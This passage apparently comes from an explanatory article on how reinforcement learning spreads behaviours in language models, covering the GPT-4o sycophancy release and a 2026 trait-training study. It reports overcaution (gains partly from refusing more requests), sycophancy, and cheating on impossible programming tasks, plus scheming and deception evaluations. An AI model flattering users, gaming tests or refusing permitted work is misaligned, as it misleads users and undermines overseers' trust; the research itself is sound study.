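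OpenAI's standard evaluations of the GPT-4o update looked good before its release, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers, who had used the model at length, said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It later added such tests and said that behaviour problems could block a launch. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* reports that Ryan Lowe, who had helped to present InstructGPT and has since left OpenAI, considered it risky to use thumbs-up data at all.

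### Training for honesty and caution

A reward can also spread desirable behaviour. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, tested this at OpenAI with traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and attention to risk. A language model wrote realistic conversations that put each trait under pressure, in fields from medicine to engineering. In one, a user wants to update the firmware of hundreds of warehouse robots within 50 minutes because a visiting director would like brighter lights. These conversations replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data. A comparison model started from the same point and received the same amount of training, but only on the usual data.

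The reward was based on written criteria for a good answer in each conversation, not on human preferences. The researchers describe no comparisons by human raters. People chose the traits, but the training was not RLHF in the strict sense.

The trained model did better than the comparison model on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 points. After correcting for multiple tests, Jagadeesh and colleagues found 30 significant improvements and three significant losses. In a stricter test, they trained a model only on health conversations, and it improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Training without any health or science conversations also improved health answers.

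They also ran a control, which the goblin case lacks. They trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model with the trait reward improved on seven. The improvement therefore came from the trait reward rather than from exposure to the conversations. But their error bars reflect variation between test questions, not between repeated training runs, so some differences between the models could still be due to chance in a single run.

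Part of the improvement comes from refusing more often. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests on the alignment evaluations, up from 13.2% for the comparison model, and 2.7% in everyday chat, up from 1.5%. Jagadeesh and colleagues reply that among questions neither model refused, scores still rose on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 0.110 on average. But seven of those 20 measure the traits that training rewarded, and the average gain on the other 13 is only 0.061. Among those 13, scores barely changed on tests of scheming (0.002) and deceptive reasoning (−0.003). Honesty and caution changed broadly, but on some of these tests the habit that spread was mostly refusing more often.

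### Did the disposition already exist?

Defenders of the reweighting view can answer that habits would also spread if training only strengthened a shared disposition the model already had. If a model plays much the same character in most conversations, as the persona selection account holds, then making that character more playful or more honest will change the model's behavior across those conversations.

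The creature mentions fit this reply quite well. They rose by a common factor, and mentions of raccoons and pigeons increased along with those of goblins, as if training had strengthened a comic style as a whole. But the published reward audit covered only "goblin" and "gremlin", so the reward may have favoured the other animals directly.

Jagadeesh and colleagues looked for shared dispositions by comparing 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations. Models that did well on one evaluation tended to do slightly better on the others, with an average correlation of 0.107, whereas chance alone would usually give between −0.019 and 0.029. This weak pattern could also arise without shared dispositions if newer models had more training against every kind of fault. Adjusting for general ability lowered the correlation to 0.063.

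The reply does not fully explain the goblin experiment. After training with no system prompt, models mentioned goblins in 46.4% of answers with other prompts, yet the helpful assistant character probably had no earlier tendency to mention them. The word and the default character both existed before training, but training connected them. A habit can therefore spread through a shared character even if that character never had it before.

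Resistance to harmful instructions is even harder to explain as simple amplification. Jagadeesh and colleagues told the models to play a careless medical adviser in one test and a careful one in another, and averaged their scores over five health and mental health evaluations. Treating the scores as probabilities of a good answer lets us calculate the scores we would expect if training had multiplied the odds of a good answer by the same factor under every instruction.

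| Instruction | Comparison model | Trait-trained model, predicted | Trait-trained model, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | – | 0.455 |
| Careful adviser | 0.483 | 0.544 | 0.548 |
| Careless adviser | 0.144 | 0.177 | 0.336 |

The prediction is almost exact for the careful adviser but far too low for the careless one. Training made good answers somewhat more likely in general and also weakened the effect of an instruction to give bad ones. The models that Dierking and colleagues trained on one side of a cultural scale likewise became worse at arguing for the other side when asked. In both cases, training changed the character the model plays by default and also how it responds to a request for a different one.

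Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that a model may learn a persona in pretraining, that a few steps of SFT may bring it out only shallowly, and that reinforcement learning may then entrench it. Their evidence that the entrenched persona resists further training is preliminary. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the trait-trained model's score on general alignment questions fell by 0.07, compared with 0.46 for a model that had not been through reinforcement learning. The comparison model lacked both the trait reward and the ordinary reinforcement learning, so the trait reward may not explain the difference.
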